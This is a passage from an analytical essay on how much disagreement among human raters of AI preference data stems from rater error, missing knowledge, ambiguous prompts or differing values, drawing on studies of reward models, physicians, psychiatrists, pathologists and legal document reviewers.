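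Finally, a factual disagreement can persist even after both sides see the same evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both sides found the study they agreed with more convincing, and reported holding their original view more strongly afterward. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a question of fact, but a rule that treats persistent disagreement as a difference in values would have classified it as a question of values.

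The separate questions about beliefs and values that can expose spurious unanimity also help here, if the developer asks them before and after the discussion. If a rater's estimate of how dangerous it is to stop the medicine changes and the vote follows, the original vote probably rested on a belief about the facts. If the vote changes but the estimate doesn't, the rater has either reconsidered their values or given in to the group. Asking again in private a week later would help tell these apart, since raters who only went along with the group would have less reason to keep doing so.

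None of this helps with a mistake that everyone shares. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups discussed only the texts they had disagreed on, and most reviews by senior professionals are also limited to cases where raters disagreed.

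## How much of the disagreement in AI preference data is error?

Nobody has a reliable figure. Published figures range from 2% to 64%, mainly because each study defines error differently and examines different labels. Obvious slips seem to account for a small part of the disagreement. Competence gaps may account for more, but the studies that sort disagreements by cause have no separate category for them, and studies comparing lay people with specialists rarely check who was right.

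### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, categorized disagreements between raters in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compare each pair of responses and say whether one is slightly or significantly better or the two are tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's scores for two responses serves as that rater's preference. The paper counts a pair as divided if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

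They drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 pairs in each dataset on which raters had disagreed. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to the same pair.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
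| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described such a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long.

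Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error, and that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts affect more than 75% of them. Xu and colleagues later read the study as showing that pure rater error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements.

The table doesn't support that reading, because its last row counts mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by raters. When a response contains a false claim, raters may disagree because one of them missed it, which is a competence gap, or because both noticed it but cared about it to different degrees. No row covers raters who clicked the wrong side or skimmed the responses, so the sorting could not have found these errors, however common they were. The 14% and 24% are therefore neither an estimate of rater error nor an upper limit on it.

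The shares for style are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, without asking the raters for their reasons, and they sorted only pairs on which raters disagreed. If responses differ just as much in length when raters agree, length explains little of the disagreement. A preference for length can also hide a lack of knowledge. In the medicine example, an outside reader could easily attribute the uninformed raters' choice of the fuller explanation to taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many other votes may be non-attitudes.

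The three researchers sometimes disagreed about the causes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. However, this measure counts only exact matches between whole sets of causes. A statistic that gives credit for partial matches was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

MultiPref would allow a better test because it has two crowdworkers and two experts judge each comparison. The experts have graduate degrees in relevant fields, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). If missing knowledge causes many of the disagreements, the two experts should agree with each other more often than the two crowdworkers do, especially when a response contains a factual mistake. But Zhang and colleagues pooled all four votes.

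### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues' results on reward models don't depend on what caused the disagreements. They trained several models and measured the gap between each model's scores for the two responses. For one model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 scores, the gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response and 1.22 when they were divided. It was 1.34 when raters significantly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 even when most raters called a tie.

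A narrow gap should therefore be a poor sign that raters are divided, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was. Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, the ordinary reward models identified the divided pair between 40% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This was true even of models trained on every individual vote.

They also trained models that predict a spread of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean and a variance, and training matches the predicted shares of "tied", "slightly better" and "significantly better" to the raters' answers. This version predicted which response raters preferred as accurately as the ordinary models did, and it identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A second version, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on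 HelpSteer2, a modest improvement.

Language models that judge other models' outputs have a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the pairs raters disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When raters disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model whose developer deliberately chose a stricter policy would therefore score lower.

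### Labels that eight reward models rejected

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for rater mistakes in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They checked its labels against eight high-scoring reward models. All eight contradicted the human label in 7% of comparisons, and five to seven did in another 19%.

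Yeh and colleagues then had three new raters judge 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the models. The new raters explained their choices and, unlike the original raters, could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Yeh and colleagues used these explanations to identify six sources of unreliability and estimate each source's share in three kinds of problem case.

| Source | Models and new raters reject the label | Both responses are bad | New raters disagree |
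|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some of the mislabelling is hard to dispute. For a question about what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original label favoured a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

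But the 64% comes only from labels that all eight models and most of the new raters rejected. Even if the figure held for every label that all eight models contradicted, it would amount to only about 4.5% of the dataset. The cases where the new raters disagreed with one another are closer to the question here, and mislabelling explained 2% of them. Most of the rest involved taste, criteria or thresholds. Two raters have different thresholds when they see the same flaw but only one thinks it matters enough to decide the comparison.

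None of the six sources is a lack of knowledge. If a rater prefers a response because they believe its false claim, their choice could be classified as mislabelling or as different criteria, depending on their written explanation.

Yeh and colleagues propose cleaning the data by reversing every label that all eight reward models contradict. By their own estimates, some of these labels reflect subjective preferences, which they otherwise want to keep. Reward models trained on similar data may favor the same kinds of responses, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a mistake than agreement among eight independent judgments would be.

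### The same items in two formats

Some of the disagreement among the original Anthropic-HH raters may come from the rating format, which made them choose between two responses even when both were harmful. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from the same dataset. They recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course and assigned two to each item. Each rater judged the same items twice, once by scoring single responses from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better of two responses and saying how much better it was.

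Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But the raters mostly disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two raters were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were ambiguous in both. Chance alone would give about 0.11, given how many items were ambiguous in each format.

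This is a problem if we call an item "subjective" or "hard" because raters disagreed about it once. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. They may be right, but noise could produce much of the same pattern. Individual raters gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time, and reversed it 12% of the time. As the previous section showed, people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. With two raters per item, one rater's mistake can make an item look ambiguous. Having raters repeat one of the formats would have shown how much change to expect from noise alone.

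### Why the shares of error don't compare

| Study | What counts as error | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A mistake in a response | Divided pairs | 14% and 24% |
| Yeh and colleagues | A label that is clearly wrong | Labels rejected by all eight models and the new raters | 64% |
| Yeh and colleagues | A label that is clearly wrong | Cases where new raters disagreed | 2% |
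| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | A label whose writers all withdrew their reasons | All distinct labels | 15% |

As shares of all pairs, the first two rows come to about 5.5% for MultiPref (14% of the divided 39%) and about 5.8% for HelpSteer2 (24% of 24%). Their closeness to the 4.5% for Anthropic-HH is a coincidence, because the first two figures are shares of pairs in which a chatbot made a mistake, while the third is the share of labels on which a rater did. Either kind of mistake can occur without the other.

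A fourth definition, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), would change the count again. It treats logical inconsistency as error and reserves "disagreement" for differences that leave the underlying order of preference intact. In every pair that Zhang and colleagues sorted, raters preferred opposite responses, which would not count as legitimate disagreement under this definition.

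A comparable figure would require taking one sample of disputed items and, for each item, repeating the ratings to find slips, fact-checking both responses, and asking each rater whether they had noticed any errors. None of the sorting studies did all three.

### Trained raters and the public

There is some evidence that ordinary raters lack knowledge they need. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that when people rated comparisons again, those without a language model to help with facts matched the verified labels less often than those with one, particularly on objective tasks. If the people who produced the verified labels also had a model's help, that would explain some of the difference, but a competence gap should also produce a larger difference on objective tasks. Some developers now select raters for knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required raters to have relevant degrees for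 science questions and work experience for programming questions.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings from highly educated staff, who had several rounds of training in rating, with ratings from people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of chatbot responses on topics including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. They gave the same answer on 70% of the pairs and preferred opposite responses on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner.

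The paper's main text calls the trained group "domain experts", but the appendix describes training in rating, not in the subjects of the prompts. The trained raters may have noticed errors that the public missed. They may also have learned to report differences that the public considered too minor to matter, which would be a difference in thresholds. Some of the prompts were mathematical, so someone could check which group was right when the two differed on those prompts. Giving the public group the same guidelines and asking them to rate again would show how much of the gap came from the training.

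### Lay users, dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compare two chatbots' answers to 25 questions in their field. Ten lay users per field and GPT-4 judged the same answers.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists agreed with one another | 75% | 72% |
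| GPT-4 agreed with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 agreed with lay users | 80% | 80% |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-4 lean towards lay preferences because lay people supplied most of the feedback in their training. That is plausible, but the study doesn't report how often lay users and specialists agree with each other. Suppose each group gives one answer per dietetics question. If GPT-4 agrees with lay users on 80% of questions and with dietitians on 64%, the two groups could agree with each other on anywhere from 44% to 84%. At the top of that range, lay users would agree with dietitians more often than dietitians agree with one another. The gap between 80% and 64% is also only four questions out of 25.

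The specialists' explanations suggest that both knowledge and priorities contributed to the disagreement. One dietitian rejected a response for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another because it failed to warn a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist objected to a response that offered a likely diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. These objections draw on knowledge that most lay users don't have.

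Other explanations were about how to talk to patients. Specialists often preferred short, plain answers and answers that referred the reader to a professional, while GPT-4 tended to treat more detail as greater clarity. One psychologist liked a brief answer because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. That reason is a belief about patients, which could be right or wrong. A preference for referring people to professionals may rest on evidence about outcomes or on a view of how much people should manage for themselves, as with the raters in the medicine example.

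Lay users made an overall choice without giving reasons, so we can't tell whether they missed the errors or wanted something else. Szymanski and colleagues could find out by showing lay users the specialists' factual corrections and asking them to choose again.

### Legal advice from lawyers and a chatbot

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave lay people in Britain short pieces of legal advice about traffic, planning and property. Three lawyers and ChatGPT had answered the same 18 questions. Each participant saw one answer per question and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

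When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they gave ChatGPT's an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. When participants in the first experiment did know the source, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. A third group tried to guess the source and did only slightly better than chance.

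Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was accurate, and no lawyers rated it, so their study doesn't show that lay people can't recognise good legal advice. They don't claim to know why people preferred ChatGPT's advice, but they suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) but harder to read by a standard formula. Lawyers also tend to hedge, and a reader who has to decide what to do may want a clear answer.

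A few examples suggest that knowledge matters too. One question referred to section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer wrote that this presumably meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something different. If the lawyer was right, a reader who felt more confident in ChatGPT's answer was relying on a mistake they could not have noticed.

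To settle whether readers preferred ChatGPT's answers for their style or because they missed the errors, other lawyers could mark the errors in every answer without knowing who wrote it. If readers preferred ChatGPT's answers even when those answers were accurate, style would be the better explanation. If readers lost confidence in the inaccurate answers after seeing the corrections, they had lacked the knowledge to spot the errors.

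All three comparisons used chatbots from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often today's models mislead lay readers. Newer models probably make fewer errors that a dietitian or lawyer would spot at once. The remaining errors could be harder for lay raters to detect, which would make competence gaps more difficult to measure.

### When demographic groups rate safety differently

Researchers have also looked for patterns across demographic groups. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately recruited a varied pool of raters for DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings. Xu and colleagues note that this allows researchers to compare groups. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ali and colleagues (2026) that the demographic composition of the raters can change what a model learns to do.

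A difference between groups shows that the disagreement isn't just random clicking, but it does not show that the groups have different values. Suppose 60% of older raters and 40% of younger ones mark a response about a medicine as unsafe. It might seem that older people are more cautious. But suppose half of the older raters know that the medicine is dangerous to stop, compared with a quarter of the younger ones. Everyone who knows this marks the response as unsafe, and so do 20% of everyone else, whatever their age. That gives

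$$0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.40$$

The whole gap comes from knowledge. If the developer told everyone about the danger, it would disappear.

Xu and Jurgens point out that ambiguous language can also produce disagreement that follows people's identities, because members of different groups interpret it in systematically different ways. Chua and colleagues give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia, which added Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If raters from Sabah chose 1963 more often than raters from Kuala Lumpur, the groups would differ even though nobody was wrong and values played no part, and a more precise question would remove the difference.

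Chua and colleagues ran an experiment in which 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. They take this as evidence that several cultural viewpoints are valid, and that choosing a single winner discards some of them. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The participants' written reasons are therefore better evidence of distinct viewpoints than the 79% is. The experiment shows that raters often find several responses acceptable, so a forced choice between two can make them look more opposed than they are.

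Some group differences are much more likely to reflect values. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported keeping the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Facts about what the policy achieves might change some minds, but the question is mainly about fairness. Still, a developer who inferred values from ethnicity or region would misjudge roughly a quarter to a third of each group.

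To find out whether a gap in safety ratings between groups reflects values, a developer could give raters the same facts and a precise question, then compare raters from each group who did equally well on relevant reference items. If the groups still differed, values would be a much more likely explanation, though the groups might be using the rating scale differently.

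## Why do doctors and lawyers disagree with their own colleagues?

Doctors and lawyers disagree with their colleagues for the same reasons as other raters, despite their training. Specialists who grade medical images often overlook small details or draw the line between two grades in different places, and discussion settles many of these disputes. Lawyers who sort documents for a lawsuit seem to make many plain mistakes, but only if one senior lawyer has the authority to decide which answers are correct. Psychiatrists' disputes over how a chatbot should talk to patients are the hardest to classify, because a view that sounds like a value may rest on an untested belief about what helps people.

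### Physicians' judgements in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. To check the test itself, physicians read models' responses and marked whether each one met a written criterion, such as telling someone in an emergency to seek care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

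Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the labels (1 for "met", 0 for "not met") into three parts:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means few physicians are strict or lenient across the board. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians could still hold very different standards. Suppose one is strict about safety warnings and lenient about clarity, and another is the reverse. If both pass the same share of responses overall, the physician term would be zero even if they disagreed on every case. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model that gave each physician a separate standard for each criterion, and the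 new term seems to have absorbed about half of the criterion's share. That is roughly 8% of the variance, more than three times what overall strictness explains.

They describe the remaining 81.8% as case-specific disagreement, but it also includes differences between cases that physicians agree about. Their model has no term for the case, so differences in response quality end up in the residual. If one response plainly meets its criterion and another plainly fails, the labels will vary even when every physician agrees on both. By a rough calculation, this accounts for more than a quarter of the residual. Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time, and with labels of 0 and 1, the variance between physicians on the same case is half that rate, or 0.11. Overall strictness accounts for 0.004 of this, which leaves about 0.106 of the residual as disagreement. The other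 0.042 comes from the differences between cases.

The 0.106 still combines stable personal standards, gaps in knowledge and slips. No physician judged a case twice, so the data can't separate them. Suppose all physicians had the same steady answers, and each gave the wrong one by accident one time in eight. Any two would disagree in 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 of cases, or 22%. The overall disagreement rate alone can't rule out slips as the whole explanation, but they probably aren't, since some kinds of case produced many more disputes than others. Borgohain and Mariathas guess, based on repeat readings by pathologists, that slips could make up 20% to 40% of the residual.

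Their most useful result is about missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had agreed in a separate exercise on what kind of uncertainty the prompt contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases disputed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, and genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This is underspecification, like the patient in the invented example who never named the medicine. By contrast, if trials of a medicine conflict, physicians can agree that they conflict and that a good response should say so. (The same physicians might still disagree about whether to prescribe it, which HealthBench didn't ask them.)

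The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't hold the criteria constant, so physicians may have judged the prompts with missing context against criteria that are harder to apply.

The analysis also provides very little evidence about competence gaps. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians judged differently within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had received. They acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect.

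### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In HealthBench, physicians hardly differed in overall strictness. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much larger differences between individual raters in a much smaller group. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then each rated the same 360 responses, which four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response stated the limits of what an AI can do.

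The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and by convention anything under 0.40 is poor. The values may be low partly because few of the responses were bad. An intraclass correlation falls when the items are alike, even if raters disagree no more than usual, and the three psychiatrists' average scores were all between 3.6 and 4.2.

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, where their scores deviated by an average of 0.602 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues stress suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, but the averages there were slightly lower, at 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The average for ADHD was 0.461. This pattern is worrying for anyone who trains a safety filter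 on such ratings, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is only about a seventh of a point.

At least on boundaries, two psychiatrists disagreed because they followed different rules, not because they were careless. One gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while the other spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5. Nobody rated a response twice, so we can't test consistency directly, but someone who gives the same score 92% of the time is clearly following a rule. In an interview, this psychiatrist said they gave high scores only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. A sentence in the instructions could have made both apply the same rule, although they might still have disagreed about which rule chatbots should follow.

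Jafari and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected agreement statistic, of −0.203 for boundaries. They interpret the negative value as showing that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant difference in strictness is enough to produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders.

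### Are clinical frameworks values or beliefs?

Jafari and colleagues conclude from the interviews that each psychiatrist followed a coherent clinical "framework". The first put avoiding harm above everything else. The second cared most about whether a response would keep people engaged and lead them to seek help, and the third cared most about cultural context. If so, they disagree about norms, and averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

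The evidence that the third framework is coherent has a flaw. Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every factor, including the two that concern harm. They later treat high scores on those two factors as more harmful, noting that the third psychiatrist, the strictest on empathy and boundaries, also gave the highest harm scores (4.73 and 4.78). That would fit a consistently severe view of chatbots, but if 5 was the best score, this psychiatrist considered the responses almost harmless.

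The frameworks also contain many claims about cause and effect. The second psychiatrist worried that a safe but cold response might make someone close the chat and not try again, and the third claimed that a response that works in one community could be completely wrong for another. Both are predictions. All three psychiatrists may want patients to survive and recover, and disagree only about which responses achieve that. If so, they disagree about facts that nobody has established. The first psychiatrist remarked that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. If that is right, all three lack the knowledge to settle the dispute, and giving any one of them more weight wouldn't help.

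An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could show some users, chosen at random, a reminder that they are talking to an AI, count how many in each group go on to contact a professional, and show the psychiatrists the results. If the reminder drove people in crisis away, the strict psychiatrist might drop the rule, which would mean it had rested on a belief, or keep it because people have a right to know what they are talking to, which would make it a value.

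Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists had already practised together, that longer discussion might have produced conformity, and that there is no correct answer to find. The second point is fair, given how often people go along with a group. The third assumes the conclusion. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response", but patients do have outcomes, even if they take months to appear.

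### Breast biopsies

Even pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, often disagree about atypia, meaning cells that look abnormal but aren't cancer. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an American study in which pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies were concordant 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia. In another American study they cite, pathologists who read the same biopsies twice gave the same diagnosis in 53% of atypia cases.

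HealthBench lacks repeat ratings like these. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that a pathologist who disagrees with a colleague about atypia might well have disagreed with their own earlier reading. A single dispute is therefore very weak evidence that the two pathologists hold different standards.

In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues asked 13 breast specialists in the United Kingdom and Ireland to judge ten biopsies that a local group had failed to agree on. The specialists' agreement (kappa) was 0.22 when they worked alone and 0.6 after they met twice to discuss the cases.

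| Biopsy | Atypia or not, before | Atypia or not, after |
|---|---|---|
| Case 5 | 9 to 4 | 11 to 0 |
| Case 7 | 10 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Case 4 | 7 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Case 10 | 7 to 6 | 5 to 4 |

In case 7 the majority reversed, so at least three specialists must have changed their minds. Perhaps nobody did in case 4, since only nine specialists voted the second time and the six who saw no atypia could be the same six as before. Some of the improvement in kappa may therefore come from a change in who attended.

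The meetings also showed why the specialists disagreed. In normal tissue of this kind, the cells line up in one direction, and pathologists call the breakdown of this order "loss of polarity". Some specialists treated it as a sign of atypia, and others as a sign that atypia was absent. They disagreed about what a piece of evidence means, not because they were careless or wanted different things for the patient. Following patients for long enough might show who was right, but this study couldn't, because El Sheikh and colleagues had chosen only biopsies from women whose later tissue samples and first follow-up mammogram were benign.

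El Sheikh and colleagues propose a broader definition of atypia because the existing one doesn't cover everything experts recognise. Revising the definition is the remedy for underspecification, but choosing the new boundary also involves values. Under British guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening. A woman with flat atypia has a second procedure and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years. A broader definition would put more women through this in the hope of catching more cancers early.

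Competence gaps matter too, at least between generalists and specialists. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports low agreement on some lesions and good agreement on others, and recommends standard criteria and specific training. That recommendation depends on the specialist usually being right, which agreement figures can't show.

### Adjudication against majority vote in eye disease

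Researchers who need one answer per case often use adjudication. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, for example, three experienced pathologists read 240 slides alone and then met to settle on a diagnosis for each. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much adjudication adds to a majority vote.

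Three retina specialists each graded 1,958 photographs on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. They then discussed every photograph on which they had differed until all three agreed. If the final consensus is taken as correct, each specialist working alone had found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

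Independent slips would produce almost exactly this result. If each specialist misses 22% of cases, and their misses are unrelated, then at least two of the three will miss

$$3 \times 0.22^2 \times 0.78 + 0.22^3 \approx 0.12$$

or 12% of them.

Krause and colleagues also compared the specialists' consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and had a retina specialist assign a likely reason to each of the 193 differences. In 36%, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease, and 16% were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed. None of these is a difference in values, though nobody asked the ophthalmologists, who might have given other reasons.

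Imprecise rules also caused some of the disagreement. When checking for a related condition, some specialists had counted fatty deposits within a zone twice as large as the protocol allowed. The official grades were also unclear in places, for example on whether an image with many bleeds was moderate or severe. Many disputes disappeared once the three specialists had agreed on more precise definitions, so they were partly writing the standard as they applied it.

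The consensus could still be wrong, because the same three people produced it and discussed only the photographs on which they had differed. There is some outside support for it, though. Krause and colleagues gave a grading algorithm sharper images and measured how well it detected mild or worse disease, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Judged against the consensus, it improved from 0.952 to 0.984. Judged against the majority vote, it barely improved. Sharper images should help most with tiny signs, so it seems that the consensus recorded real signs that the majority vote had left out. (The algorithm's designers had adjusted it using other consensus grades, which may have helped it a little.)

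### Lawyers and a final authority

Earlier research on legal advice suggested that lay readers can miss mistakes a lawyer would notice, but lawyers also miss things that other lawyers notice. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests, and teams of reviewers read thousands of documents to find them. Two teams rarely pick the same ones. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, asked whether teams differ because relevance is a matter of opinion or because reviewers make mistakes.

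The data came from a 2009 research competition on document search. Law students and contract attorneys labelled 49,285 documents for seven mock requests, and the competing teams could appeal any label. Each request had a senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, who wrote the guidelines and ruled on the appeals. The teams appealed 2,976 labels, and the Topic Authorities overturned 89% of them.

Grossman and Cormack then reviewed a sample of the overturned labels, with up to 50 from each group. They judged that the Topic Authority had been clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and that about 5% were arguable. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline. In one clear mistake, a contract attorney decided that an email asking for $80 in fantasy football dues had nothing to do with fantasy football.

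They also used a game to show that people can often disagree even when there is a right answer. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out the ones that were taller than wide. Some pairs of players agreed on as few as 12% of the letters. Every answer can be checked with a ruler, and the players' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

The study has several weaknesses, which Grossman and Cormack mostly acknowledge. Both had been involved in the competition, and they looked only at labels that a Topic Authority had overturned. Their judgement of what was clear is also open to question. They treat an email in which someone mentions "shredding" until 11am as clearly about destroying documents, but the word is also slang for snowboarding.

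In a small test within the study, Cormack reviewed Grossman's decisions on a request for which she had been the Topic Authority. He picked out ten documents, nine that he considered arguable and one that he thought she had got wrong. She judged the ten again without seeing the earlier labels. She repeated five of her decisions, reversed three and called two documents arguable. These were the most doubtful documents in the sample, so her overall error rate must be far lower than this. But only one of the nine documents that Cormack had called arguable seemed arguable to her. If two experts can't agree on which documents are arguable, the 5% figure depends heavily on who classifies them.

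"Human error" also includes both careless mistakes and misunderstandings. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, an earlier version of the study, Grossman and Cormack (2011) estimated that about 95% of the first labels were accurate, because the teams appealed so few. But the Topic Authorities overturned 29% of the "relevant" labels and only 2.6% of the "not relevant" ones. The rate for "relevant" labels also varied by request, from 2.5% for one about football to 60% for one about "prepay transactions", a type of commodity deal. Tired reviewers would make careless mistakes on both requests, so the difference suggests that many reviewers didn't understand the deals or the guidelines. They needed better training or clearer instructions rather than more votes on each label.

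### How an authority turns disagreement into error

When one lawyer writes the guidelines and settles every dispute, "relevant" comes to mean relevant by that lawyer's standard. A reviewer who reads the request differently is wrong by definition, even if their reading is reasonable. The football request covered fantasy football, gambling on football and related activities. The guidelines added that a joke about football didn't count unless it mentioned a specific player, team or game. Before that rule, a reviewer who marked a more general football joke as relevant was reading the request broadly, but afterwards the same label was a mistake.

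A legal team needs rules like this because it has to hand over one set of documents. Its raters extend someone else's judgement to new cases, as Coyne describes. But the 90% measures how clearly the guidelines settled the disputes. It doesn't show that lawyers who had read only the original request would have agreed, or that another Topic Authority would have written the same guidelines.

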